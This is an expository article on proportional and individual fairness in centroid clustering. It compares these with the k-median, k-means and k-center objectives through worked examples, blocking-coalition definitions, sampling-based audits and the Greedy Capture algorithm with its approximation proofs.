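# Proportional and individual fairness in clustering, compared with the k-median and k-means objectives

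## Clustering people: centres, distances and total cost

Clustering sorts a collection of points into groups whose members lie close together. In its most common form, centroid clustering, an algorithm picks a small number k of centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. Often the points are pixels or sensor readings, and it doesn't matter which of them end up far from a centre. But sometimes each point stands for a person, such as a resident of a city that plans to build k parks or a patient in a medical study, and the choice of centres determines who gets good or poor service.

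Proportional fairness and individual fairness are two ways to judge a choice of k centres for n people. Proportional fairness requires that no group of at least n/k people has another possible centre that is closer to every member than their nearest chosen centre. Individual fairness requires that each person has a chosen centre within the distance that takes in their nearest n/k people. The usual way to judge a clustering is instead to add up how far everyone is from their nearest centre.

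### Agents, centres and distance

The setting has n agents (data points that stand for people, each of whom prefers to be close to a chosen centre) and a set C of allowed locations for centres. Between any two locations x and y there is a distance d(x, y). Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space*, list the rules that d has to obey:

- d(x, x) = 0
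- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality

Under the triangle inequality, a detour through y never shortens the trip from x to z. Proofs about fair clustering repeatedly use the consequence that two agents within distance r of the same centre are within 2r of each other. Locations whose distances obey these rules form a metric space. Distance can be geographic, or it can measure how much two patients' records or two people's opinions differ.

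The set C depends on the problem. It may consist of vacant lots, or it may equal the set of agents, as when a population picks k of its own members to represent it. In Euclidean space, it may include every point.

A clustering is a set X of k locations from C, called centres. Each agent i uses the nearest centre, so the distance that matters to i is d(i, X), the smallest d(i, c) over all c in X.

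### Three ways to total the distances

The three classic objectives start from the same numbers d(i, X) and combine them differently. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, the paper that introduced proportional fairness for clustering, define them as follows:

- k-median cost: the sum of d(i, X) over all agents
- k-means cost: the sum of d(i, X)² over all agents
- k-center cost: the largest d(i, X) of any agent

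Suppose five agents are at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 on a line, and we can place one centre anywhere.

| Centre at | Distances of the five agents | k-median cost | k-means cost | k-center cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 12 | **16** | 150 | 12 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 10 | 20 | **130** | 10 |
| 7 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 7 | 29 | 175 | **7** |

The figures in bold are the lowest possible for any location, so the best centre is different for each of the three objectives. Position 2 is the median of the agents' positions, 4 is their mean, and 7 is the midpoint between the two extremes.

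The centre moves from 2 to 4 because k-means squares the distances. The move puts three agents 2 units farther from the centre, leaves the agent at 3 equally far away, and brings the agent at 14 only 2 units closer, so the total distance rises by 4. With squares, the distant agent's term falls by 44, from 144 to 100, while the other four terms together rise by 24, from 6 to 30. With the centre at 2, the agent at 14 accounts for 75% of the k-median cost and 96% of the k-means cost. Squared distances also break the triangle inequality: the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Charikar, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) identify this in *An Improved Greedy Approximation for (Metric) k-Means* as the obstacle that for years kept the better k-median techniques from carrying over to k-means.

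With two centres, the best solution under every objective has one centre at 14, and 1.5 is an optimal location for the other. One agent, a fifth of the population, then has its own centre, and the other four share the second.

### The best clustering is usually out of reach

For five agents, one can find the optimum by hand, but in general all three problems are NP-hard. A method guaranteed to solve every instance quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution. The k-means problem is NP-hard even with two clusters, and *The Bane of Low-Dimensionality Clustering* (2017) cites proofs that k-median and k-means remain NP-hard for points in a plane.

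Approximating the optimum is also hard. According to Charikar and colleagues, under standard assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost below about 1.74 times the optimum for k-median, or about 3.94 times for k-means, in every metric space. For k-center the limit is 2, and a simple greedy algorithm reaches it. The best guarantees are just over 2 for k-median and just over 5 for k-means, or just over 4 for k-means in Euclidean space.

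Practitioners mostly use something simpler, Lloyd's algorithm. It starts from k centres, typically random data points, then assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can raise the k-means cost, and there are finitely many ways to divide the points, so the procedure always stops. Confusingly, people also call this procedure "k-means". *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the k-means problem from the k-means algorithm, which is a heuristic, a method that isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

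Lloyd's algorithm can stop at a solution much worse than the best one. With six agents at 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and 101 and k = 3, the best solution gives each neighbouring pair its own centre, at a k-means cost of 1.5. Suppose the algorithm starts with centres at 0, 100 and 101. The four agents on the left are assigned to the first centre, which moves to their mean, 5.5, while the other two centres stay where they are. Every agent is then already assigned to its nearest centre, so the algorithm stops, at a cost of 101. If the starting centres are three different agents chosen uniformly at random, the algorithm ends at this solution one time in five.

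Arthur and Vassilvitskii's *k-means++* (2007) proposed a better way to choose the starting centres. The first centre is a random data point. Each later centre is a data point picked with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. On the six agents, this start leads into the same trap only about once in 200 runs. Arthur and Vassilvitskii also proved that the expected cost is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the optimum on any input. Reddy's *The Exact Approximation Ratio of k-means++* (2026) gives the exact worst case for every k, which is about 7.9 times the optimum for k = 10.

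Typical results are much better than the worst case, though the choice of starting centres still matters. In a draft of their paper, Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006) ran both methods 20 times on a data set of 1,024 cloud measurements with k = 10. Lloyd's algorithm from random starts had an average cost of 7,553.5 and a best run of about 6,139. With k-means++ starts, the best run was about 5,632 and the average was about 6,151, close to the best run from random starts. When an experiment compares a fair clustering with "k-means", the baseline is normally the output of a heuristic like this, and the true minimum cost may be lower.

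### Who could object, and on what grounds

The bad solution for the six agents, with centres at 5.5, 100 and 101, has a cost of 101 where 1.5 was possible. The agents at 0 and 1 have a more specific complaint. They are a third of the population, there are three centres, and a centre at 0.5 would cut their distances from 5.5 and 4.5 to 0.5 each. This complaint does not depend on any total. It requires a group, an alternative that every member prefers, and some reason to think the group has a right to it.

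Better optimisation would remove the complaint in this case, but not always. Chen and colleagues give an example in which even the exact k-means or k-median optimum leaves a third of the population with a complaint.

Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve by acting together, makes this idea precise. A coalition is any group of players. In *The Core of an N Person Game*, Scarf (1967) tests a proposed outcome that the players can reach together by checking whether any coalition could, with what its own members control, give every one of them more than the proposal does. Such a coalition blocks the proposal, and its move to the alternative is a deviation. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition blocks. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, Aumann (1961) described these as the outcomes "from which there is no tendency to move away"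 and credited the first explicit definition to the game theorist Donald Gillies.

The core can be empty. Suppose three people divide 100 euros and any two of them can take the whole sum. Whatever the split, somebody receives something, so the other two hold less than 100 euros between them and can both gain by taking it all. Scarf proved that the core is never empty in "balanced" games. The definition uses weights on coalitions, chosen so that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to one. A game is balanced if, for every such choice of weights, all the players together can secure any payoffs that every coalition with positive weight can secure for its own members. The three-person game is not balanced, because if each pair has weight one half, each pair can secure 50 euros for both its members, but 50 euros for everyone would take 150 euros, and only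 100 are available.

### Why n/k people earn a centre

A coalition in a market can withdraw with its own goods, but residents who dislike the location of a park have no park of their own to withdraw with, so a definition of the core for public goods must specify what a dissatisfied group may claim. Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, extended the core to public goods, which many people enjoy at once. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, applied it to cities that let residents vote on part of the public budget. In their definition, a group S of the n residents may deviate with its proportional share of the budget B, (|S|/n)·B. An allocation is in the core if no group could use its share to make all its members better off.

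When voters divide a budget, the core falls between funding projects in order of votes and making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Suppose one project has the support of barely more than half the voters and another has the support of the rest. Funding in order of votes can give the first project everything, while the core splits the money roughly in half. Now suppose all voters but one want the first project and the last voter wants the second. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible splits the money equally, so one voter directs half the budget. The core gives that voter's project 1/n of the budget, where n is the number of voters. Anyone who thinks need should outweigh numbers will prefer the equal split. The closest clustering objective to the rule that produces it is k-center, which depends only on the worst-off agent.

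Chen and colleagues applied the proportional rule to centres, which they treat as public goods that people share. A group S's proportional share of the k centres is k·|S|/n. This is at least one whole centre exactly when |S| is at least n/k. With 100 people and four centres, that takes 25 people. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2019), who introduced individual fairness in *A Center in Your Neighborhood*, reach the same number from the average number of people each facility serves, which is n/k when k facilities serve n people.

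A population of n people contains at most k separate groups of size n/k, so separate groups can never claim more than k centres. A slightly smaller threshold also works. If a group needs more than n/(k+1) members, at most k separate groups can exist, because k + 1 of them would need more than n people. In the example, 21 people would then be enough. In work on voting, the first threshold is called the Hare quota and the second the Droop quota. Clustering papers mostly use the Hare quota, but Cookson and colleagues use the stricter Droop version.

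The rule needs no list of protected groups. Any large enough set of people counts, whether or not they share a recognised trait such as a neighbourhood or an illness. Unlike a sum of distances, the rule never weighs one person's distance against another's, because each member of a coalition compares only their own distances to the old and new centres. But it does assume that people want to be close to a centre, which is more plausible in some applications than in others. The assumption is easy to accept for the public parks that Chen and colleagues discuss. Jung and colleagues have hospitals, schools and fire stations in mind, where a bad location burdens a district for decades. Cookson and colleagues point to work on citizen panels, where the centres are the panel members and being close to one means resembling them. They also mention short lists of opinions meant to represent a large debate,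 and the siting of transit stops.

The rule guarantees nothing to groups below the quota. With the first five agents again, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, and two centres, a claim needs at least 2.5 agents, so in practice three. Suppose both centres are on the left, at 0.5 and 2.5. Four agents are then half a unit from a centre, and the fifth is 11.5 away. The k-median cost is 13.5, although a cost of 4 is possible. The placement still satisfies the rule, because no new location would be closer for three of the agents than their current centres, and the agent at 14 cannot make a claim alone.

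## Proportional fairness: no group of n/k agents could all do better

Suppose 300 people live along a straight road, and their region can build three parks anywhere on it. Fifty people live at position 0, another fifty at 20, and a hundred in each of two towns at 1000 and 1001. The quota n/k is 100 people.

Parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5 minimise the k-median, k-means and k-center objectives. The people at 0 and 20 are at distance 0 from a park, and the 200 people in the towns at 1000 and 1001 are 0.5 from the park they share. The k-median objective is therefore 200 × 0.5 = 100, the k-means objective is 200 × 0.25 = 50, and the k-center objective is 0.5. But the town at 1000 has a third of the population, and a park there would cut every resident's distance from 0.5 to 0. The same is true of the town at 1001.

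This is a numerical version of the example Chen and colleagues use to motivate their definition. In their example, a large suburb lies far from two small, dense districts, and each of the three areas holds a third of the people. The clustering that minimizes the objective gives the suburb two parks, because the long distances there add a lot to the total, and the two districts share one. In the 300-person version, the settlements at 0 and 20 are the suburb.

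### Blocking coalitions

Given a clustering X, a blocking coalition is a group S of at least ⌈n/k⌉ agents (n/k, rounded up to a whole number) for which some allowed location y satisfies

d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every agent i in S.

X is proportionally fair if no blocking coalition exists. Equivalently, for every allowed location y, fewer than n/k agents are closer to y than to their nearest chosen centre.

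With parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5, exactly 100 people would gain from a park at y = 1000, so the plan fails. Moving the shared park to 1000 satisfies one town, but then the 100 people at 1001 would gain from a park there. Satisfying both towns takes a park in each, which leaves one for the suburb. It can go at any position c between 0 and 20. The townspeople are at distance zero and cannot gain, so a coalition would need all 100 people in the suburb. No coalition forms, because a location better for those at 0 must be left of c, while one better for those at 20 must be right of it. If c were outside the range from 0 to 20, all 100 would gain from a park at the nearer end.

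The fair plans therefore have one park at 1000, one at 1001 and a third anywhere from 0 to 20. Their k-median cost is always 1,000, ten times the minimum. Their k-means cost is lowest when the third park is at 10, but it is still 10,000, or 200 times the minimum.

Not everyone will find this outcome fairer. Under the plan that minimises the clustering objective, nobody lives more than half a unit from a park. Under the fair plan, 100 people live 10 units from a park so that 200 people can each live half a unit closer to one. Proportional fairness ignores the sizes of the townspeople's gain and the suburb's loss because each person compares only their own distances. In favour of the fair plan, the towns hold two thirds of the population but get only one of the three parks under the other plan.

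Some populations have no exactly fair clustering, so Chen and colleagues also define an approximate version. For α ≥ 1, a clustering X is α-proportionally fair if there is no group S of at least ⌈n/k⌉ agents and no location y such that

α · d(i, y) < d(i, X) for every agent i in S.

Setting α = 1 gives the exact definition, and larger values weaken it. In a 2-proportionally fair clustering, a large enough group may still have a better location, but at least one member's distance would fall by no more than half.

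The optimal plan is not α-proportionally fair for any α, because a new park would reduce a hundred people's distance to zero. This happens only because each town is a single point where a park can be built. Suppose instead that the only vacant lots are at 0, 10, 20, 999.9, 1000.5 and 1001.1. Parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5 are still optimal. A park at 999.9 would reduce the distance for residents of 1000 from 0.5 to 0.1, a factor of five, and one at 1001.1 would do the same for the other town. So 5 is the smallest α for which the plan is α-proportionally fair.

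Recent papers often call the same condition the "α-core". *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) traces that name to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024), which is about choosing citizens' panels by lot.

### Why larger groups gain nothing by asking for several centres

Chen and colleagues start from a more general principle, that a group of at least r·⌈n/k⌉ agents may demand r centres. One might expect this to allow more complaints, since perhaps 200 people could agree on two new parks even though no 100 people could agree on one.

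A larger group can block with several centres only if some n/k of its members can block with one. Suppose that 200 people propose two locations, and each of them is closer to at least one of the two than to any current park. If each person goes to the nearer one, at least 100 people go to the same location. All of them are closer to it than to any current park, so they form a blocking coalition with a single centre. The argument works for any r, because r locations cannot divide r·n/k people without one of them receiving at least n/k. In the example, when the 200 townspeople demand parks at 1000 and 1001, each town is demanding its own park.

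The argument assumes that people care only about their nearest centre, so a large group can receive less than its proportional share of centres. Micha and Shah (2020), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited*, describe an urban area of 10,000 people and ten small communities of 100 each, with eleven parks to build. They argue that equal entitlement would give the urban area ten parks. Proportional fairness does not guarantee this. Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Proportionally Representative Clustering*, put 10,000 agents at one point and 1,000 at another, also with eleven centres. Placing one centre with the 10,000 and ten with the 1,000 is proportionally fair, because everyone is at distance zero from a centre.

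Counting only the closest centre is adequate if a second park next door is worth nothing to someone who already has one. But parks get crowded, and when the centres are members of a citizens' panel, a group with ten seats has more influence than a group with one. For panels, Ebadian and Micha measure a person's distance to the q-th closest member instead of the closest. When q is more than 1, the splitting argument fails, and giving larger groups a claim to several seats becomes an additional requirement.

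### What each condition does

A coalition blocks a plan if it has at least n/k agents and every member would strictly gain from the same new centre. Changing any part of this definition changes which plans are fair.

In the fair plan with parks at 0, 1000 and 1001, the fifty people at 20 live 20 units from a park. Each of them would gain 40 times as much from a park of their own as a townsperson would gain from replacing the shared park, but fifty people are too few to meet the size requirement. If fifty were enough, each of the four settlements could demand a park, and no plan with three parks would be fair.

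Because every member of a coalition must gain, each person has a veto over the coalitions that include them. Suppose one person moves from 0 to 20, so that 49 people live at 0 and 51 at 20, and the suburb's park is at 0. Moving the park to 20 would lower the suburb's total distance from 1,020 to 980, but the 49 people at 0 would then be 20 units from the park, so the hundred do not block. In *Proportional Fairness in Clustering*, Kellerhals and Peters (2023) compare proportional fairness with a stricter condition they call the transferable core, which looks at a group's total distance. By that standard, the hundred would have a valid complaint.

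Chen and colleagues point out that satisfying one member of each large group is not enough, because the rest of the group may still meet the n/k quota without that person. With the shared park at 1000, half of the 200 townspeople are content, but the other hundred still block.

The suburb accepts a park at 10 because a coalition must agree on a common centre. The fifty people at 0 want the park farther left, and the fifty at 20 want it farther right. Together they are entitled to one park, but no single location is better for all of them. This condition means that a coalition normally consists of people who live near each other, without anybody drawing district boundaries.

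A coalition counts against proportional fairness only if every member would be strictly better off, so a tie can leave it short of the quota. Suppose one resident of the town at 1001 moves to 1000.5, the existing parks are at 0, 20 and 1000, and the only other lot near the towns is at 1001. The 99 people still at 1001 want a park there, but the person at 1000.5 is equally far from the lots at 1000 and 1001 and gains nothing, so the coalition is one short. *Revealed Preference Analysis of Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2025) explains the difference between the weak core and the strict core for people who trade houses. The weak core excludes outcomes that some group could improve on for every member, while the strict core also excludes those that a group could improve on for one member without hurting the others. Proportional fairness follows the weak core, which is sensible if a coalition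 has to organise itself, since an indifferent person has no reason to join. Ties matter less when centres can go anywhere. Here, a park at 1000.9 would be closer for all hundred people.

### The Hare quota and the Droop quota

For 300 people and three parks, the Hare quota is 300/3 = 100, and the Droop quota is 76, the smallest whole number above 300/4. *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2025) describes the Droop quota as the smallest possible one. If the 300 people lived in four separate towns of 75, a threshold of 75 would make every plan with three parks unfair for any finite α.

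Any clustering that is fair under the Droop quota is also fair under the Hare quota, because every group that meets the Hare quota also meets the Droop quota. The reverse is not true. Suppose 20 people leave the town at 1001, ten moving to 0 and ten to 20, and the parks are at 0, 20 and 1000. The 80 people still at 1001 are one unit from a park, and there are enough of them to block under the Droop quota but not under the Hare quota.

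The Hare and Droop quotas differ most when there is a single centre. Cookson and colleagues note that a Hare coalition must then include the whole population, while a Droop coalition needs only a strict majority. With one park for the 300 people in the original example, the Hare quota would allow any location from 0 to 1001. The Droop quota would allow only 1000, because at any other location some majority would gain from moving the park.

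Most work on committee voting uses the Hare quota, as clustering papers do. Real elections more often use the Droop quota, and Kellerhals and Peters give the example of Scottish council elections, which use it with slight modifications. *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* (2025) criticises fixed quotas because they can leave out a group that falls just short even when a more balanced committee is available.

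### Properties that follow from the definition

Proportionally fair clusterings are weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other set of k centres is closer for everyone. If one were, by the splitting argument at least n/k agents would share a nearest centre in that set and could block with it alone. A fair clustering may still leave room for changes that help some people and hurt nobody. With four parks for the 300 people, the quota is 75. Parks at 0, 1000, 1001 and 1002 are then proportionally fair, because only the fifty people at 20 could gain from a new location. Moving the park from 1002 to 20 would help those fifty without hurting anyone. A planner still needs a second criterion, such as low total distance, to choose among fair clusterings.

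Proportional fairness is also scale invariant. Multiplying all distances by the same number, as in converting miles to kilometres, changes both sides of each comparison equally, so it does not affect whether a clustering is fair. The exact version depends only on which of two locations is closer to a person, so squaring the distances does not affect it either. In the approximate version, squaring the distances also squares the approximation factor, so a clustering that is 2-proportionally fair for distances is 4-proportionally fair for their squares. When the distances combine several features, such as age and income, changing the units of just one feature can change who is close to whom, and this can affect both versions.

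Chen and colleagues list robustness to outliers as another advantage, since only groups that meet the quota can claim a centre. Suppose a data error moves one person from 0 to −1,000,000. The optimal plans under k-median and k-means now give that person a park. Proportional fairness does not require this, and parks at 10, 1000 and 1001 remain fair. But it also allows parks at −1,000,000, 1000 and 1001, because the error leaves 99 people in the suburb, one short of the Hare quota. Those 99 people would then live 980 or 1,000 units from the nearest park. Under the Droop quota, they could block this plan.

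Because the definition covers every large enough group, it needs no data on protected attributes such as race or sex. Micha and Shah argue that this can help because planners may not know in advance which groups need protection, and because an algorithm may satisfy a rule about listed attributes while defeating its purpose. Chen and colleagues note that if a racial minority lived in one of their dense districts, the guarantee would protect the residents even if the planner had no data on race. But a minority spread evenly across the region gets no guarantee of its own, because the definition protects people only as members of a large group that would all gain from the same location.

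### Auditing a clustering

The definition covers so many groups that checking it may look hopeless. Three hundred people can form more than 10⁸¹ different groups of exactly 100. But for a given location y, the group most likely to block consists of the people whose distances would shrink by the largest factors. Chen and colleagues use this to audit any clustering X:

1. For each unchosen location y and each agent i, compute the ratio d(i, X)/d(i, y), the factor by which i's distance would shrink.
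2. For each y, find the ⌈n/k⌉-th largest ratio.
3. Take the maximum of these numbers over all y.

The result is the smallest α for which X is α-proportionally fair, so X is exactly fair if the result is 1 or less. If the hundredth-largest ratio for some y is 5, a hundred people would be at least five times closer to y, so they block X for every α below 5. At α = 5, no coalition can block X by moving to y, because at most 99 people have a ratio above 5 and a coalition needs 100.

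For the version with vacant lots, an audit of the cheapest plan, with parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5, gives these ratios:

| New park at | 50 people at 0 | 50 people at 20 | 100 people at 1000 | 100 people at 1001 | 100th-largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 999.9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.45 | **5** |
| 1001.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 5 | **5** |

The maximum is 5, as before. For parks at 10, 999.9 and 1001.1, the audit gives 0.5, so the plan is exactly fair. A new park at 0 would cut fifty people's distance from 10 to 0, but the hundredth-largest ratio is for the people at 20, whose distance would double.

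With m possible locations, the audit takes a number of steps proportional to (k + m)·n. Such an audit is useful because, as He, Vollen and Elkind (2026) argue in *Check, Please*, many practitioners will keep using k-means and will only want to know whether its output represents people adequately. He and colleagues also prove that checking a richer rule, under which larger groups must receive several nearby centres, is coNP-complete, so no fast method exists for it unless P = NP. Proportional fairness is easier to check because finding a violation only requires counting, for each possible location, the people who would gain from a new centre there.

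If centres may go anywhere in a plane, there are infinitely many locations to test. Micha and Shah prove that testing only the agents' own positions at most doubles the factor. Suppose every member of a group would be more than 2α times closer to some location y than to their nearest centre, and let j be the member nearest to y. For any other member i, the distance to j is at most d(i, y) + d(y, j), which is at most 2·d(i, y). The whole group is therefore more than α times closer to j's position than to their nearest centres, so checking the agents' positions would reveal the violation.

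### Auditing from a sample

For a city with millions of residents and thousands of possible locations, even this audit is slow. Chen and colleagues prove that a random sample of residents is enough. For a clustering X and a location y, consider the share of the population that would be more than α times closer to y than to any chosen centre. X fails to be α-proportionally fair exactly when this share reaches 1/k for some y. With a sample whose size is on the order of

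(k³/ε²) · log(m/δ),

the shares in the sample are within ε/k of the true shares for every X and every y at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The size of the population does not appear in the formula.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can differ from the true average. For a fixed X and y, keeping the error to at most ε/k requires a sample size proportional to k²/ε². The remaining factor comes from the logarithm of the number of combinations of X and y. There are at most m^(k+1) combinations, so the logarithm grows no faster than k·log m.

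Suppose a city has 100 vacant lots and wants three parks, and set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, sampling about 3,700 residents is enough to audit one given plan. Sampling about 9,100 is enough for the estimates to hold for all plans at once, which matters if the planner used the same sample to choose the parks.

A clustering that is α-proportionally fair for the sample has a slightly weaker guarantee for the full population. With probability at least 1 − δ, no group of (1 + ε)·n/k or more people can block it at the same α, but groups between n/k and that size may still be able to. In the 300-person example, each town is exactly a third of the population. If each town happens to make up only 32% of the sample, the plan that minimizes the clustering objective has no violation in the sample, although both towns can block it in the full population.

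The formula also fails when the number of possible locations is infinite. For Euclidean space with t dimensions, Micha and Shah replace it with a sample size on the order of k²·(t·k·ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε², which does not depend on m. Their proof uses the fact that the agents who are more than α times closer to y than to a given centre lie inside a ball, or on one side of a plane if α = 1. The agents who would gain from y therefore lie in the overlap of k such regions. The family of such overlaps has a low VC dimension, which measures how many ways a family of shapes can divide a set of points, so a moderate sample accurately estimates the population inside all of them at once.

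## How much proportional fairness can be guaranteed

An audit measures how far a given clustering is from proportional fairness, but it does not show whether a better clustering exists. For some populations, no clustering is exactly fair. Chen and colleagues prove this with six agents, six allowed locations and k = 3, so that any two agents meet the quota. Three of the agents and three of the locations are near each other, at these distances:

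| Agent | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| a₂ | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| a₃ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The other three agents and locations have the same distances among themselves and are extremely far from the first three. With three centres for two areas, one area gets at most one centre. Because the areas have the same distances, we can assume it is the one in the table. If its centre is at x₁, agents a₁ and a₂ are at distances 4 and 2 from it, and both would halve their distance at x₃, so they block. If the centre is at x₂, a₂ and a₃ also block, because both would halve their distance at x₁. If it is at x₃, a₁ and a₃ block, because both would halve theirs at x₂. So no clustering of these six agents is α-proportionally fair for any α below 2.

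The triangle inequality limits the gain in this example to a factor of 2. If the distances were 1, t and t² instead of 1, 2 and 4, both members of the coalition would always gain by a factor of t. The distance from a₁ to x₁, t², can be no longer than the route through x₂ and a₃, which has length 1 + t + 1. So t² ≤ t + 2, and t is at most 2.

The table also describes an election with three voters and three candidates, in which each voter prefers nearer candidates. Two of the three voters prefer x₃ to x₁, two prefer x₁ to x₂, and two prefer x₂ to x₃. Whichever candidate wins, a majority prefers another. Condorcet showed in 1785 that an election may have no candidate who wins every pairwise comparison (*Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections*, 2026).

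The example includes a second area to lower the quota. With three agents and one centre, a Hare coalition would need all three agents, but the centre is always one agent's favourite, so they cannot block. With six agents and three centres, the quota is two agents, so a majority within one area is enough to block.

When voters only approve or disapprove of each candidate, there is always a stable committee (one in the exact core), even under the Droop quota. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) gives a fast algorithm to find one.

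Exact proportional fairness can be impossible even with ordinary distances in the plane and no restriction on where centres go. Micha and Shah put six agents at the corners of two distant equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, and allow three centres. The agents of one triangle then have to share a centre x. Their distances to x add up to at least √3, because the middle of the triangle minimises that sum and is 1/√3 from each corner. The distances of the two agents farthest from x therefore add up to at least 2/√3. These two agents are 1 apart, so they can choose a point on the line between them that shrinks both distances by the same factor, at least 2/√3 ≈ 1.155.

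### Greedy Capture

Since exact fairness can be impossible, the practical question is which α an algorithm can guarantee. Chen and colleagues answer it with Greedy Capture, which works as follows:

1. Start with no centres and a ball of radius 0 around every allowed location.
2. Grow all the balls at the same speed.
3. When the ball around an unopened location contains at least ⌈n/k⌉ unserved agents, open a centre there and count those agents as served.
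4. When the ball around an open centre reaches an unserved agent, count that agent as served too.
5. Stop when no unserved agents remain.

Each new centre serves at least n/k previously unserved agents, so the algorithm opens at most k centres. If it opens fewer, the planner can put the remaining centres anywhere, because an extra centre never increases anyone's distance to the nearest centre.

For the 300 people on the road, the quota is 100. At radius 0, the balls around 1000 and 1001 each contain the hundred people who live there, so parks open at both locations. At radius 10, the ball around position 10 reaches the fifty people at 0 and the fifty at 20, so the third park opens there. This is the fair plan with the lowest k-means cost. In the version with six vacant lots, the lots at 999.9 and 1001.1 open at radius 0.1, and the lot at 10 opens at radius 10.

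A computer can sort the m·n distances between locations and agents and process them in order instead of growing the balls continuously, so the running time is roughly proportional to m·n.

### Why Greedy Capture is never worse than 1 + √2

Chen and colleagues prove that Greedy Capture always finds a (1 + √2)-proportionally fair clustering, where 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. Suppose a group S of at least n/k agents could block this clustering, meaning that for some location y, every member's distance to the nearest open centre is more than α times its distance to y. Let r be the distance from y to the farthest member of S, so the ball of radius r around y contains all of S. There are then two cases to consider.

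**No open centre is within r of any member of S.** Every member is then still unserved when the balls reach radius r, so the ball around y contains at least n/k unserved agents and the algorithm opens y. This contradicts the assumption, because y is within r of every member.

**Some member i is within r of an open centre x.** Moving to y shrinks i's distance by a factor of at most z = r/d(i, y). Now take the member j who is farthest from y, at distance r. Agent j can reach x by travelling to y, then to i, then to x, so

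d(j, x) ≤ r + d(i, y) + r.

Dividing by r shows that j's distance shrinks by a factor of at most 2 + 1/z. Both agents must gain by more than α, so α is less than the smaller of z and 2 + 1/z. As z increases, 2 + 1/z decreases, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens when z² − 2z − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is z = 1 + √2, so α is less than 1 + √2.

The two agents' gains limit each other. If i is very close to y, then i gains a lot from the move, but j's distance to x is then at most slightly more than i's distance to x plus j's distance to y.

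A bound of 2.414 still permits serious complaints. If every member of a large group walks 24 minutes to the nearest park, the theorem rules out another site within 9 minutes of all of them, but not one within 10 minutes.

Chen and colleagues give an instance on which Greedy Capture reaches this bound in the limit, and a version of it fits on a line. Suppose a village has three agents at 0, 1.41 and 3.37, and centres are allowed only at 1 and 2.39. An identical village lies far away, and k = 3, so two agents meet the quota. The ball around 2.39 contains two agents at radius 0.98, just before the ball around 1 does at radius 1. The algorithm therefore opens 2.39 in both villages and never opens a third centre. In each village, the agents at 0 and 1.41 could move to location 1, which would cut their distances from 2.39 and 0.98 to 1 and 0.41, making both about 2.39 times closer. Adding a third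 centre could fix this in only one of the villages.

Placing centres at location 1 in both villages gives an exactly fair clustering, because only one agent in each village would gain from a move to 2.39. The algorithm misses this solution because a ball that fills slightly earlier captures an agent needed to fill the ball around the better location.

Chen and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their experiments and proposed a second method, Local Capture. It starts from k random centres and a target value of α. Whenever a group can block with some location y, it adds y and removes the centre that the fewest agents use. If it stops, its result meets the target, but it may run forever, and for a low α there may be no set of k centres that meets the target. In practice, people run it for a limited time with different targets to find the lowest one for which it stops.

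### Better guarantees in Euclidean space and on trees

In Euclidean space, with centres allowed anywhere, Micha and Shah prove that Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2. The general proof uses a ball around y, but in Euclidean space a smaller ball contains the whole coalition. For α > 1, the points that are at least α times closer to y than to x form a ball with radius α/(α² − 1) times d(x, y), a fact that goes back to Apollonius of Perga. For example, if x is at 0 and y is at 3 on a line, the points at least twice as close to y as to x run from 2 to 6. A ball of radius 2 around 4 covers them, while a ball around y would need radius 3.

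Let x be the open centre whose ball first reaches a member i of the coalition, and write D for d(x, y). The whole coalition lies in Apollonius's ball, whose middle is an allowed location. Greedy Capture must therefore serve some member by the time the radius reaches αD/(α² − 1), which means that d(i, x) is at most this large. Agent i is also more than α times closer to y than to x. By the triangle inequality,

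D ≤ d(i, x) + d(i, y) < (1 + 1/α) · d(i, x) ≤ D/(α − 1).

This is possible only if α is less than 2, so no coalition can block at α = 2.

The improvement depends on the shape of Euclidean balls. Micha and Shah also study the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate, and the L∞ distance, which takes only the largest difference. For both, Greedy Capture's factor can still be as bad as 1 + √2, and some populations have no clustering with a factor below 1.4.

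On a line where centres can go anywhere, exact fairness is always possible. Opening a centre at every ⌈n/k⌉-th agent from left to right achieves it. Only agents strictly between two neighbouring centres could gain from a location between them, and they are too few to block. In the 300-person example, this method puts the parks at 20, 1000 and 1001.

Micha and Shah extend this result to trees, which are networks without loops, such as a road system in which any two places have only one route between them. Centres can go at any junction. Their algorithm picks one junction as the root and works inwards from the ends of the branches:

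1. At each junction, count the remaining agents there and farther out.
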